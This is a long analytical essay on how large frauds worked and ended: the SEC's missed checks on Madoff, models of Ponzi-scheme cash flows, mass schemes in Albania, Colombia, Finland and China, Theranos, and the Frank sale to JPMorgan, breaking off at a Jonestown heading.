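The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's investment business. In 1992 it suspected his associate of running a Ponzi scheme and made sure the associate's customers got their money back, but did not ask whether Madoff had taken that money from other clients. In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices examined him at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. Both focused on front-running.

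After a 21-page report from Markopolos arrived in November 2005, one of the examiners, Lamore (2005), emailed a colleague that earlier talk of a Ponzi scheme had "spooked" him. He felt much better after reading the report because he thought he understood Madoff's operations in more detail than Markopolos did. He also pointed out that Markopolos hoped to make money by uncovering a fraud.

Most of what the examiners knew about those operations came from Madoff. Kotz's experts said that the most critical step in any such case is to confirm the trades with an independent third party. A financial institution that Madoff said he used for his trades told the SEC that his account had no activity for the period in question, and an industry regulator told the SEC that he held no options on a date it had asked about. The SEC did not follow up on either answer, though both should have alarmed it.

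A call to the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps central records of who holds American shares, would have been the decisive check. In May 2006 Madoff testified that his clients' shares were at the DTC and gave the SEC his account number. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* reprints his later statement to the inspector general that he thought it was "the end game" and that the SEC would call the DTC on Monday morning. He was astonished that the SEC never called.

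Madoff then used the failed examinations in his sales pitch. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had already looked at his business.

Yet plenty of people did not believe him. Kotz found that many private firms with no legal power to demand documents did basic checks and decided not to invest. They saw the same warning signs as the SEC, but they could protect themselves by staying away, and most had little reason to do more.

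### How his customers ended it

The fraud showed signs of strain before it collapsed. In June 2005 one of Markopolos's colleagues learned that Madoff was trying to borrow from a large European bank. Madoff's reported returns fell from above 10% a year in the 1990s to single digits after 2000. By 2007 another company was marketing a fund that would let people invest about three times their own money with Madoff by borrowing the rest.

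During the financial crisis of 2008, funds of funds needed cash to pay their own clients, but many of their investments were hard to sell without a heavy loss. They had invested with Madoff because he seemed safe, and their money was supposedly in shares of large American companies, which anyone can sell in a day. According to Markopolos, the funds therefore went to Madoff first for cash because they trusted him.

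Madoff could not meet the requests. He told two senior employees that the business was "all just one big lie" and that he had "absolutely nothing", according to Advisen's summary of the SEC's complaint against him. The scheme ended on December 11, 2008, about sixteen years after the first of the six earlier complaints, none of which had stopped it. Most of the customers whose requests brought it down still believed that their money was there.

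### Persuasion, standing and power

Madoff used no force on his clients, and the SEC's failure did not require bribes. Kotz found no evidence that improper connections influenced anyone's work on the examinations or investigations. In that respect, the case is better evidence for the power of persuasion than Stanford's. Madoff deceived customers, fund managers and government lawyers with talk and false paperwork. Five of his former employees were convicted of faking trading documents and account statements, according to Financial Advisor's *Madoff Bankruptcy Costs Top $1 Billion Six Years After Fraud*.

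But he also had a genuine reputation, and it is hard to imagine the fraud growing nearly as large without it. When sceptics asked how he could beat everyone else at a common strategy, he pointed to his firm's technology and to what it learned from the huge number of orders it handled. The firm really did handle those orders. A stranger with the same charm and fake statements could not have given that answer, and a phone call would have exposed a false claim to have been chairman of Nasdaq. Such a stranger could probably have expected to take in something closer to the $14.7 million raised by the typical promoter in Deason and colleagues' sample.

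Madoff's fraud depended on invented returns as well as reputation. Markopolos's firm had sold an honest product similar to the one Madoff described, with about two thirds of the market's return and a third of its risk, but dropped it because customers in a rising market wanted higher returns. The firm was less famous than Madoff's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the invented returns brought in money that a truthful account would not have.

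Madoff also had to persuade far fewer people than he harmed. The Justice Department paid more than 40,000 victims, but most of the losses ran through the feeder funds. He gained more by winning over the managers of a few large funds, and paying them well with their own clients' money, than he could have through thousands of separate conversations. Nobody knows what share of the people who considered investing turned him down.

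Madoff's billions gave him less power than the same amount of wealth of his own would have. He owed the money to people who could ask for it back at any time, so he had to keep enough cash to pay them. Spending a billion dollars on a project of his own would have brought the collapse closer. He could choose how to use the cash in the meantime, but he mostly used it to keep the fraud going.

That was partly his choice. A promoter who didn't mind getting caught could spend all the cash at once on something clients could not take back. The fraud would end much sooner, but the money would briefly give the promoter real power.

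## Why Ponzi schemes run out, and how much of a country they have reached

Madoff kept his fraud going for decades, while Charles Ponzi, the Boston swindler such schemes are named after, lasted about seven months. Ponzi sold well, and was taking in about $1 million a week by the end. Much of the difference in how long they lasted lies in how much each man promised to pay back, and how soon.

### How the cash runs out

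Artzrouni (2009), in *The mathematics of Ponzi schemes*, modelled a fund that promises more than it can earn. The model needs only a few quantities:

- S is the cash the fund really has.
- P is its paper value.
- s is the amount of new deposits per year, and r_i is the rate at which that amount grows.
- r_n is the interest rate the promoter really earns on the cash, which may be close to zero.
- r_p is the interest rate the promoter promises.
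- r_w is the fraction of their supposed balances that investors withdraw each year, so yearly withdrawals, W, equal r_w × P.

Interest compounds continuously, so a promised rate of 0.10 turns $100 into $110.52 after a year. The cash grows with real interest and new deposits, and shrinks with withdrawals:

change in S = r_n × S + s − W

The paper value follows the same rule, except that it grows at the promised rate:

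change in P = r_p × P + s − W

A deposit adds the same amount to S and P, and a withdrawal takes the same amount from both, so the gap between them comes entirely from the invented interest. The promoter's own spending, which these equations leave out, would widen the gap. Investors decide how much to withdraw based on P, but the promoter has to pay them out of S.

Whether the fund survives depends mainly on whether new deposits grow faster than the promised interest rate. Suppose the fund promises 10% a year and investors withdraw 20% of their balances each year. If deposits grow at 15% a year, withdrawals level off at 80 cents for every new dollar deposited, and the fund can continue. If deposits grow at only 5%, withdrawals rise towards $1.33 for every new dollar, and the cash eventually runs out. In general, let r_w be the withdrawal rate, r_i the growth rate of deposits and r_p the promised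 rate. After deposits have grown steadily for long enough, the ratio of withdrawals to new deposits approaches r_w / (r_w + r_i − r_p), provided that the denominator is positive. This ratio is below one only if r_i is larger than r_p.

A fund that opens with a very large deposit from customers can fail even when later deposits grow quickly, because the first investors' withdrawals may drain it too soon. A fund whose deposits grow slowly can survive if the manager puts in enough of their own money, a case Artzrouni calls philanthropic. In one example, the manager promises 15% a year, actually earns 4%, and receives $1 million a year from investors who withdraw 12% of their balances annually. To stay solvent, the manager would have to put in more than $275 million at the start, and would end up richer by keeping that money and never opening the fund.

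### Charles Ponzi's seven months

Ponzi started in December 1919 with only $150, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cunningham, Trustee of Ponzi, v. Brown et al* (1924). He told people he was buying international postal coupons in some countries and selling them in others at a 100% profit, thanks to the wild exchange rates after the First World War, but he made no investments of any kind.

Artzrouni takes the promise to be a 100% profit in 90 days, or about a quarter of a year. The continuous rate that doubles money in that time is ln(2)/0.25, which is 2.773 a year. An investor who kept reinvesting would expect to have 16 times the original investment after a year.

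The court described a different offer, in which Ponzi's notes promised $150 in 90 days for every $100 lent, though he routinely paid them in full after 45. A sum reinvested for a year would grow about fivefold on the written terms and about 27-fold on the terms he honoured in practice. Artzrouni's figure lies between the two, so it is a reasonable basis for a rough calculation.

Ponzi took in about $10 million over the seven months, including $200,000 on the last day. If deposits grew at a steady rate, they must have started at about $3,100 a day and doubled roughly every five weeks, far faster than the rate of interest Ponzi promised. Artzrouni estimated from the claims still outstanding at Ponzi's trial that the notes had a paper value of $12 million at the end of July 1920, against about $7.8 million in cash. On these estimates, Ponzi was paying out about a quarter of what he took in and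 was in no immediate danger of running short of cash.

Deposits can't double every five weeks for long, so Artzrouni worked out what would have happened if they had levelled off at $200,000 a day, as much as Ponzi was taking in at the height of his fame. The cash would have run out about nine months later, even with deposits holding steady. Solving the equations month by month shows that the cash would have kept rising for the first four months, to about $18 million. Withdrawals would then have overtaken deposits, reaching about $470,000 a day by the end.

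He never got that far. Officials began investigating, and on July 26 he stopped selling notes but kept paying the old ones. On August 2 a Boston newspaper published an article by one of his recent employees that declared him hopelessly insolvent. Crowds struggled for eight days to get their money out of his bank, and by August 9 his account was overdrawn by $331,000. To build confidence, Ponzi had offered to refund the original loan on any note before it fell due, so nobody had to wait.

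According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Ponzi had taken in $9,582,000 and issued notes promising $14,374,000. He also paid his agents a commission of 10%, or as much as 15% according to the First Circuit's ruling on the same bankruptcy, *Cunningham v. Merchants' Nat. Bank* (1925). A loan of $100 therefore cost him at least $60 beyond the $100 he had to return. The Supreme Court wrote that he was "always insolvent and became daily more so, the more his business succeeded". After seven years of litigation, his investors got back 37 cents for each dollar they had put in.

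### Why modest promises last

At a promised return of 10% a year, debts double in a little over seven years. At Ponzi's rate, they grow sixteenfold in one year. To keep a promise like his, a promoter who attracts 100 depositors this year would need 1,600 next year and about 105 million five years after starting, which is roughly the population of the United States in 1920. At 10% a year, the promoter would need about 161 depositors in that fifth year.

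A promoter who promises modest returns also has more time if recruitment stops. Suppose he has kept every dollar that investors paid in, earns nothing on it and gets no new deposits. If he promises 10% a year and investors withdraw 5% of their balances annually, the cash lasts almost 14 years. With Ponzi's promised return and the withdrawal rate that Artzrouni estimated for Ponzi's customers, it lasts about six months. Madoff's promises were about this modest, so he could survive bad years that would have ruined Ponzi within weeks.

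A low rate doesn't guarantee that a scheme will last, though. Many of the promoters in Deason and colleagues' sample also made modest promises, yet the typical scheme lasted only about three years, much less than the equations allow. Presumably many of these promoters spent too much of the cash, never found many investors or got caught.

### When there is nobody left to recruit

In Artzrouni's model, deposits either grow forever or stop growing on a chosen date. In Parodi's (2026), from *From Ponzi Schemes to Benign Investment Dynamics*, they slow down because the pool of possible investors is finite.

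In this model, every investor pays in the same sum, receives a fixed payment each period and gets the original sum back after a lock-up, during which nobody can withdraw it. Existing investors recruit new ones, at first adding a fraction n of their own number each period. This fraction falls in proportion to the share of potential investors who have not yet joined, so it is n/2 when half of them have joined.

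Let r be the payment per period, as a fraction of the sum invested. If the money earns nothing and no lock-up has ended, the fund's cash rises while the recruitment rate is above r and falls afterwards, so it peaks when the share of the pool that has joined reaches 1 − r/n. Suppose recruitment starts at n = 20% per period. If the promoter pays 5% per period, the cash rises until three quarters of the pool have joined, but if the promoter pays 15%, it rises only until a quarter have. The cash can therefore start to fall long before the promoter runs out of people to recruit, and it does so sooner when the promised payments are higher.

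Parodi also shows that such a fund doesn't have to collapse. In one example, the first ten investors put in 30 units of money and the promoter contributes 100. The fund actually earns 3% per period and pays investors 5.2%. With a lock-up of seven periods, it fails at about period 81. With a lock-up of five, it pays everyone in full, because fewer people have claims on it at any one time and the number of claims shrinks as recruitment declines. The promoter also makes a profit, but would have made more by simply investing the 100. This fund is barely a Ponzi scheme, because it has real earnings and a large starting stake.

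The pool in such a model can be smaller than a country's population, because people can't invest if they have no savings or never hear of the scheme. We have to look at past schemes to see how large the pool can get.

### Two thirds of Albania

The Ponzi schemes with the largest recorded reach in a country were in Albania, where several competing schemes collapsed in the winter of 1996–97. *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (Jarvis 2000, International Monetary Fund) reports that about two thirds of the population had invested. Since the population includes children, this must mean either that nearly every adult invested or that whole families were counted together. Two of the schemes, Xhafferi and Populli, attracted nearly 2 million depositors within a few months, in a population of 3.5 million. At their peak, the schemes owed investors $1.2 billion on paper, almost half of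 Albania's annual GDP, but their net take was smaller.

The schemes competed for the same savings by promising higher and higher returns. The last column of the table shows what each promised return would have amounted to over a year.

| When | Scheme | Promise | $100 after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1995 | Leading companies | 4–5% a month | $160–180 |
| January 1996 | Leading companies | 6% a month | $201 |
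| Before the May 1996 elections | Leading companies | 8% a month | $252 |
| July 1996 | Kamberi | 10% a month | $314 |
| September 1996 | Populli | More than 30% a month | More than $2,300 |
| November 1996 | Sude | Double in two months | $6,400 |
| November 1996 | Xhafferi | Treble in three months | $8,100 |

People sold their houses to invest. Farmers drove so many animals to market that one resident remembered Tirana, the capital, smelling and sounding like a slaughterhouse. On November 19 Sude missed its payments, and new deposits dried up everywhere. Four of the other companies cut their interest rates to 5% a month to look sound, but this didn't convince people.

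Riots began in January 1997. By March the government had lost control of the south, many soldiers and police officers had deserted, and looters had taken a million weapons from the armories. About 2,000 people died in the violence, and the government resigned. This is probably the largest political effect of any Ponzi scheme, but no promoter planned it or gained from it, and the owners who did not flee went to jail.

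Albania's numbers are weaker evidence about persuasion alone than they appear. The country had recently emerged from decades of near-total isolation under a communist dictatorship, and few people had any experience of financial markets. The state banks could not lend enough, so informal lenders were a familiar and useful part of the economy. Some of the largest companies also had real businesses. Many Albanians believed that these companies made money by smuggling goods into the former Yugoslavia in violation of United Nations sanctions. Jarvis notes that the companies lost an important source of income when the sanctions were suspended at the end of 1995. For a while, depositors could have had a sensible explanation for the high returns.

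The government helped too. Senior officials often appeared at company events, and several companies donated to the ruling party's election campaign. The IMF repeatedly warned the government, and critics accused the IMF of trying to shut down Albania's most successful firms. The finance ministry finally warned the public in October 1996, but it wrongly implied that companies with real investments were safe. In November, as the schemes were beginning to fail, the prime minister and the speaker of parliament accepted medals in honour of one company's anniversary.

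### Smaller shares elsewhere

No other well-documented scheme has come close to two thirds of a country.

| Scheme | Investors | Share of the population | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian schemes, 1996–97 | About 2.3 million | About two thirds | Paper value of almost half of GDP |
| DMG and DRFE, Colombia, to 2008 | 533,560 | 1.2% | Deposits of 1.2% of GDP |
| WinCapita, Finland, 2003–2008 | Over 10,000 | 0.2% | €104 million paid in |
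| Ezubao, China, 2014–2015 | About 900,000 | Less than 0.1% | About $8 billion taken |

Colombia's government shut down two separate companies, DMG and DRFE, in November 2008. DMG sold prepaid shopping cards and promised returns of 50% to 300% in six months. DRFE, short for "fast, easy, and cash money" in Spanish, promised 80% to 150% a month. *Lessons from a Bubble Burst* (Hofstetter and Rosas, 2025) reports that fewer than a fifth of the two companies' customers made a profit.

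The schemes reached a larger share of people in the regions where they began than in Colombia as a whole. Hofstetter and Rosas matched about 250,000 of the investors to a government survey of poor and middle-income households. About 11% of these investors lived in Putumayo, the remote region where DMG began, compared with less than half a percent of the other adults in the survey. This implies that at least a fifth of the adults surveyed in Putumayo had invested. In Nariño, where DRFE began, the share was roughly a tenth.

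Better-educated people were more likely to invest, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. The companies also relied on more than talk. DMG's founder, David Murcia Guzmán, funded politicians and lobbied the Colombian Congress to legalise the business. When a regulator ordered DMG to close in 2007, he appealed in local courts and reopened it under another company's name.

Ezubao was a website that claimed to match small investors with companies that needed to lease equipment. It promised returns of more than 9% a year and let people start with one yuan, about 15 US cents. Its owners advertised heavily on state television and held their annual meeting in Beijing's Great Hall of the People, but the leasing projects were fictitious. They took roughly 58 billion yuan in about a year and a half. A fraud that reaches a tiny share of a very large country can take far more money than one that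 reaches most of a small country. Ezubao took several times the entire paper value of the Albanian schemes from less than a thousandth of China's population.

### A few people did most of the recruiting

WinCapita is the smallest of these frauds by amount of money, but the best documented. A computer programmer named Hannu Kailajärvi ran it almost entirely by website and email, and he was apparently the only person who knew it was fake. He first claimed to make money by betting on horse races, then by trading currencies. He used invented names in his emails so WinCapita would seem to have a large staff.

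Nobody could join the scheme without an invitation from a member who knew them personally. Rantala (2016), in *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?*, used Finnish police interviews to trace who had invited whom. Three quarters of the investors never recruited anyone. Among those who did, the median number of recruits was two, but 2% brought in more than 20 people each, and the most active brought in 120. Many of the busiest recruiters met a lot of people every day through their jobs or positions, for example as sales representatives, corporate managers or active members of religious communities.

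To see how much these recruiters mattered, Rantala simulated networks with the same number of investors, the same proportion of recruiters and the same average number of recruits per recruiter. The only difference was that chance spread the recruits much more evenly. In the real network, every investor was within 15 invitations of Kailajärvi. In the simulated networks, reaching as many people took 161 invitations on average. Rantala also calculated the largest payment that the scheme could have made to its investors at each step without running out of cash by the time everyone had joined. It was 12.5% of the sum invested in the real network and 2.4% in the average simulated one.

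A few well-connected members therefore make a scheme grow faster and keep it more solvent, since new money arrives before old investors have collected many payments. As in other affinity frauds, members did most of the persuading, and Kailajärvi rarely dealt with investors directly. Most investors joined because a friend, relative or colleague recommended the scheme, usually after making money from it. Members also earned €200 in their accounts for each recruit, plus 20% of the recruit's supposed profits.

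### A limit on persuasion or a limit on debt

Parodi's model, which suggests that schemes fail when they run short of people, may fit Albania, where most of the population had already joined, but it doesn't fit the other cases well. Ponzi's deposits were still growing fast when he stopped taking them. About 43% of WinCapita's investors joined in 2007 and another 26% in roughly the first two months of 2008, so monthly recruitment was more than three times the 2007 average shortly before Kailajärvi fled in March. Investors had paid in over €104 million by then, but he had already paid back €89 million, according to Rantala (2017), in *Keeping Up with the Ponzis*. Only €4.8 million was left in the account, though the scheme promised investors several times their money every six months.

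So the low percentages in Colombia, Finland and China measure how many people had joined by the time the authorities stepped in or the promoter gave up, not how many were willing to believe. More might well have joined if the schemes had continued.

A Ponzi scheme runs out of cash because it owes its investors money. In Artzrouni's equation, only withdrawals, W, reduce the promoter's cash, so if investors could never take anything out, the cash would not fall even after the last recruit had joined. A deceiver who asks for gifts, unpaid work or obedience gains from each new believer without owing anything that can be demanded back. Such a deceiver could still run out of people, or lose them when they learned the truth, but would not be mathematically certain to fail from the first day.

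Investors can also keep believing in a scheme after the money is gone. When a television journalist suggested in September 2007 that WinCapita might be a Ponzi scheme, many investors trusted it more, because they saw the authorities take no action and assumed that someone had checked. Several investors still refused to accept that it was a fraud after the police showed them the evidence.

However, a promoter can't drop the promise of repayment and expect to raise the same money. Ponzi's customers lent to him because he offered a 50% profit and a refund on request, and Albanian farmers sold their cattle because they expected a return. Early payments were much of what persuaded people to join. In WinCapita, where members had to wait six months before withdrawing anything, the typical recruit joined seven months after the person who invited them, which was just long enough for the inviter to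 have some winnings to show. Because the payments that drained the fund were also the best evidence that it worked, we can't learn from these cases how many people would have handed over their savings for nothing in return.

There is some evidence that false beliefs change what people do even when the promoter asks for nothing. In *Household Responses to Phantom Riches*, Knüpfer, Rantala and colleagues compared Ponzi investors with similar people who had not invested. The investors lost about 6% of their yearly income from work, and the decline began when they joined, before the scheme collapsed. They probably worked less because they thought they were getting rich. This is a large change in behaviour for a number on a website to cause, though Kailajärvi gained nothing from it.

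A deceiver can also keep promising riches but make them harder to collect. Ponzi let his customers withdraw their money at any time, and a rush of withdrawals ended his scheme in two weeks. Kailajärvi made his customers wait six months. Someone who sells shares in a company doesn't have to buy them back at all, so the shareholders can keep believing they are rich for years without testing whether the money is there.

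## Theranos: what investors believed and what could be checked

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to build a machine that would test a few drops of blood from a pricked finger, instead of the blood laboratories ordinarily draw from a vein. The company spent far more than it earned and always needed new investors, but it never had to repay earlier investors because they had bought shares.

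Theranos, however, had to produce blood tests, and a doctor who doubted a result could send the patient to another laboratory. Madoff's customers could learn from their statements only what he chose to print. Holmes still raised most of her money after the tests had gone on sale, though many people would expect such a deception to fail quickly because talk can't make a machine work.

### What the machines could do

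Holmes told investors that her newest machine, the miniLab, could run the full range of laboratory tests on blood from a finger. The SEC's complaint (2018) alleged that Theranos never used a miniLab to test a patient's sample. When the tests went on sale in Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013, the company instead used an older machine, the Edison, which never ran more than about 12 of the 200-plus tests Theranos offered. Theranos ran another 50 to 60 on other companies' machines, which its engineers had hurriedly modified that summer to accept smaller samples. It ran the rest on ordinary equipment or sent them to outside laboratories. Holmes settled with the SEC without admitting or denying any of this, but a jury later heard much of the same evidence.

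The Edison did its few tests poorly. Before testing patients' blood, a laboratory checks that the machine gives roughly the right answer on a sample whose contents are known. Erika Cheung, who joined the laboratory straight from university, testified that about one in four of these checks failed (Judge Nguyen, *USA v. Holmes*, 2025). Staff did not use a machine on patients after a failed check, but Cheung still doubted the results from machines that had passed. According to Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director, finger-prick samples were also a problem because red blood cells burst more often in them, and the cells' contents can distort the measurements.

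The SEC's complaint also covers what Holmes told investors about the business.

| What investors heard | What was true |
|---|---|
| Theranos made all its own testing machines | Most of its tests ran on other companies' machines |
| The military used its devices on the battlefield and in medical helicopters | The military never deployed them, and three contracts brought in about $300,000 |
| Walgreens would offer the tests in 800 or 900 stores by the end of 2015 | The expansion had stalled by late 2014 |
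| Theranos was seeking approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voluntarily | FDA officials had told Holmes that she needed it |
| Revenue would exceed $100 million in 2014 | Revenue was a little over $100,000 |

### How Holmes built belief

Holmes had no medical degree and no record in business, but her board came to include two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and General James Mattis. They knew little about blood testing but had rich and powerful contacts. Kissinger asked Daniel Mosley, a lawyer to wealthy families, to look into the company. According to BloombergQuint's *Holmes Met Ultra-Rich Backers Through Kissinger’s Lawyer*, Mosley then introduced Holmes to members of three client families at a conference in September 2014. The Waltons, heirs to the Walmart fortune, invested $150 million, and the Cox and DeVos families invested $100 million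 each. Together, these investments made up almost half of the money Theranos raised from late 2013 onwards. Mosley invested about $6 million himself, so he presumably believed in the company, like the pastor in an affinity fraud who sincerely believes in the investment.

Visitors to the company's headquarters thought they were watching its technology at work. A technician pricked the visitor's finger in a room with a Theranos machine, which then ran a "null protocol", a program that made it appear to be working, while staff tested some of the blood on another company's equipment. Before the launch, Holmes also had rows of miniLabs placed in a room of the clinical laboratory and led Walgreens executives through it, although none of those machines could test patients.

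Investors also received a binder that included reports on the technology bearing the logos of well-known drug companies, and they took these reports for endorsements. Holmes admitted at her trial that she had added the logos of Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough to favourable reports. Representatives of the companies testified that they had not approved the use of their logos or independently validated the technology.

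The binder also held admiring articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, *Wired* and *Fortune*, whose writers had interviewed Holmes. An investor who read them alongside her cover letter might have thought that several independent sources agreed, when most of the information came from her. The Walgreens contract gave a similar impression of independent support. Walgreens signed it in 2010 after Holmes told its executives that the machine could do about 90% of what a large laboratory could. Later investors took the contract as a sign that the technology was ready because they assumed a national pharmacy chain would have checked.

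John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who later exposed Theranos, describes in *Bad Blood* (2018) how Walgreens tried to check the company's technology. Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, who asked to see the Theranos laboratory and proposed comparing its results with a hospital's. Theranos refused, and Walgreens went ahead anyway, partly because it feared that its rival CVS would get the deal. Holmes presented the secrecy as protection for her inventions. An honest start-up with a valuable machine would guard its secrets too, so outsiders could learn very little from a refusal. Some investors didn't press for evidence. Lisa Peterson, who handled the DeVos family's investment, testified that she feared Holmes would shut the family out if she probed too much.

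### Why a $9 billion valuation is not $9 billion

The best-known figure for Theranos is its peak valuation of $9 billion. A valuation is the price of one share in the latest sale multiplied by the total number of shares. Suppose a founder owns all 90 shares of a company, and the company sells ten new ones to an investor for $1 million each. The company now has $10 million from the sale and a valuation of $100 million. Nobody has paid anything for the founder's 90 shares, and she might never find a buyer for them at that price.

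Investors put about $945 million into Theranos over its lifetime, according to Michigan Public's *How Silicon Valley fervor explains Elizabeth Holmes' 11-year prison sentence* (2022). That is roughly a tenth of the company's peak valuation. More than $700 million arrived between late 2013 and 2015, the period the SEC's complaint covers. Holmes owned just over half of the shares, supposedly worth more than $4.5 billion at the peak, and never sold any of them.

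Very few investors were needed to produce the $9 billion valuation. Someone who paid $150 million at that valuation got less than 2% of the company, but the share price they agreed to also set the value, on paper, of all the shares nobody was selling. Fortune (2018) lists the largest losses as $150 million for the Waltons, $125 million for the media owner Rupert Murdoch, $100 million each for the Cox and DeVos families, and $96 million for the investment firm Partner Fund Management. These five account for about four fifths of the $700 million.

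The courts used smaller figures. In 2023 the trial judge, Edward Davila, ordered Holmes and Balwani, her former partner and the company's president, to pay $452 million in restitution to 12 investors and two retailers. Prosecutors had asked for nearly $900 million for all the victims. Fierce Biotech's *Theranos' Elizabeth Holmes ordered to report to prison amid appeal* reports that Davila included only investors he had specific evidence the lies had induced to invest. When sentencing Holmes, he used a loss of $121 million, because he subtracted what the shares would have been worth without the deceit.

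Business partners paid as well. Quartz reports that Walgreens gave Theranos $140 million and that the supermarket chain Safeway spent nearly $400 million on its own partnership. Much of Safeway's money went on remodelling its stores for blood tests, so a victim can lose far more than the deceiver gains.

Holmes kept little for herself. Her salary was between about $200,000 and $390,000 a year from 2013 to 2015. BuzzFeed News reported that by the time of her sentencing she had "modest assets" and larger debts, including more than $30 million in legal fees. But she could decide how to use the company's money. In early 2014 she got the board and shareholders to create a new class of shares for her alone, which gave her over 99% of the votes. Shareholders had only a few days to consider it.

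Holmes raised much less than Madoff did, but she had no withdrawals to pay, so she could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on staff, laboratories and research that she hoped would make her claims true. Theranos also gained some political influence. In 2015, after lobbying by the company, Arizona passed a law that let people order blood tests without a doctor.

This money is also harder to recover than Madoff's, because Theranos spent it on running the business rather than paying it to other customers. The judgment against Balwani, reproduced in a filing at the U.S. Supreme Court (2026), requires him to pay at least $25 a quarter while in prison.

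### Who was not persuaded

Several people with relevant expertise turned Holmes down. *Bad Blood* describes an early meeting with MedVenture Associates, a venture capital firm specialising in medical technology. The partners asked technical questions that Holmes couldn't answer, and she walked out. Google's venture capital arm also considered investing. Its head, Bill Maris, said in 2015 that it wasn't hard to see something was wrong, because a colleague had gone to a Walgreens for a test and the staff had wanted more blood than a finger prick gives.

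Pfizer worked with Theranos in 2008, and its representative found Theranos's answers to technical questions evasive. The two companies had no meaningful business dealings after that year. But Pfizer had little reason to warn anyone else, and investors later saw its logo on a favourable report.

Expertise did not always protect investors. Partner Fund Management, which invested in health care, lost $96 million after Holmes and Balwani told one of its managers, Brian Grossman, that Theranos had earned $200 million from the Defense Department. Some potential investors tried the service at a Walgreens, as Google's investor had. According to the SEC, Holmes told staff to remove from these investors' orders any test that Theranos couldn't do from a finger prick.

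The people who worked with the machines were the hardest to convince. Mark Pandori, another former laboratory director, compared the Edison's results with those from other companies' machines and found large differences. He also testified that Theranos used the other companies' machines for the accuracy tests that regulators required, although it tested some patients on its own machines. Holmes and Balwani dismissed such concerns or blamed the problems on something else.

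### How the truth came out

In 2014 Tyler Shultz, a young employee and George Shultz's grandson, wrote to Holmes about the failed checks. Balwani replied with a scornful email, and Tyler resigned. His grandfather believed Holmes. Cheung left at about the same time.

Carreyrou began investigating in early 2015 and spoke to Rosendorff, Cheung and Tyler Shultz. The company's lawyers threatened former employees with lawsuits, and Tyler's parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal fees. Holmes asked Murdoch, whose company owns the *Wall Street Journal*, to stop the story. Murdoch had more money in Theranos than any other individual, but he left the decision to the paper's editors, who published Carreyrou's first article in October 2015. It revealed that Theranos was running most of its tests on machines bought from other companies.

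In September, Cheung had written to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees blood laboratories. Its inspectors arrived unannounced that autumn and concluded that failings in the laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Holmes hired a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, to respond to their report. Das examined the company's own data from 2014 and 2015, found the Edison unsuitable for patients, and told Holmes that it seemed never to have worked. In 2016 Theranos voided every result the Edison had produced and closed its laboratories.

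The SEC brought its case in March 2018, and Holmes agreed to pay a penalty and give up control of the company. Criminal charges followed that June, after an investigation that Fox News' *Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes charged with fraud by SEC* traces to the *Journal*'s articles. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiracy and three counts of fraud against investors. It acquitted her of the charges involving patients and could not agree on three counts involving earlier investors. Judge Davila sentenced her to 135 months in prison. A separate jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, and he got 155 months.

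An appeals court upheld Holmes's and Balwani's convictions in February 2025 and refused Holmes a rehearing that May. In 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. Holmes is still in custody, but Faheid (2026) reports in *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* that officials have approved her move to a halfway house in August 2027.

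### A bank that could have checked

Theranos's investors relied on famous names and a good story, but a buyer with lawyers, analysts and a formal process for checking companies can also be deceived. JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, had all three when it paid $175 million in September 2021 for Frank, a website that helped students apply for financial aid. Frank's founder, Charlie Javice, claimed that it had more than 4 million customers, but it had about 300,000.

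The bank hoped to sell accounts to those customers, so before the purchase it asked for proof that they existed. Javice asked Frank's head of engineering to generate artificial customer data. The engineer refused, so Javice paid a data science professor $18,000 to do it. She then cited customer privacy as a reason not to give the bank the list, and the two sides agreed to have an outside data firm check it. The firm confirmed that the list had the right number of entries, but not that the people on it were real.

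After the sale, JPMorgan sent test emails to 400,000 of Frank's supposed customers. Only 28% arrived, compared with the bank's usual rate of about 99%. A jury convicted Javice of fraud in March 2025, and a judge sentenced her that September to just over seven years in prison.

The table below compares the two cases on the five questions.

| | Theranos | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Money obtained | About $945 million from investors and $140 million from Walgreens | $175 million |
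| Who had to believe | Two retailers and a small number of rich investors | One bank; a second considered buying |
| Help besides persuasion | Balwani's guarantee of a loan in 2009; legal threats against staff | A real business with real customers |
| Duration and end | About five years, until former staff and a reporter exposed it | Less than a year after the sale, when the bank's emails failed |
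| What the founder could do afterwards | Control a large company | Spend about $21 million from selling her shares |

Theranos is better evidence than Madoff's fraud of what persuasion alone can do. Madoff used a reputation he had already earned honestly, but Holmes had to win the support of her famous directors. If she persuaded them with false claims about the machine, their support was also a product of persuasion, even though their reputations were real. Theranos's legal threats mattered less, since they probably delayed its exposure but did not bring in the money. Javice's fraud is even easier to attribute to persuasion alone, though $175 million was a small purchase for JPMorgan, and the bank might have checked a larger one more thoroughly.

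### When a product has to work

Both products failed once the buyers used them. Walgreens reduced the number of stores offering the tests, partly because so many customers still had blood taken from a vein, and JPMorgan's emails bounced. Both companies had already paid by then, so the need for a working product limited how long the deceptions lasted but did not stop Holmes or Javice from getting the money.

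Using a product reveals a lie about it only to people who can tell whether it works. Most of Theranos's money came from investors, who did not depend on its tests, and the patients who did could rarely recognise a wrong result. One woman learned that her positive HIV test was wrong only after two more tests came back negative. The best protection is a test that buyers run before they pay and that the seller can't influence. Hunter's proposed comparison would have been such a test. Holmes controlled what happened to the blood in the demonstrations, and Javice supplied the list used to count Frank's customers, so both checks only looked like tests.

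Holmes's main claim could have come true, unlike that of an ordinary Ponzi promoter. If the miniLab had worked by 2015, Theranos could have used it to replace other companies' machines, and few people would have learned about the faked demonstrations. Some founders have probably told similar lies but don't appear on lists of frauds because they later delivered what they promised.

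## Jonestown: how much was persuasion and how much was force
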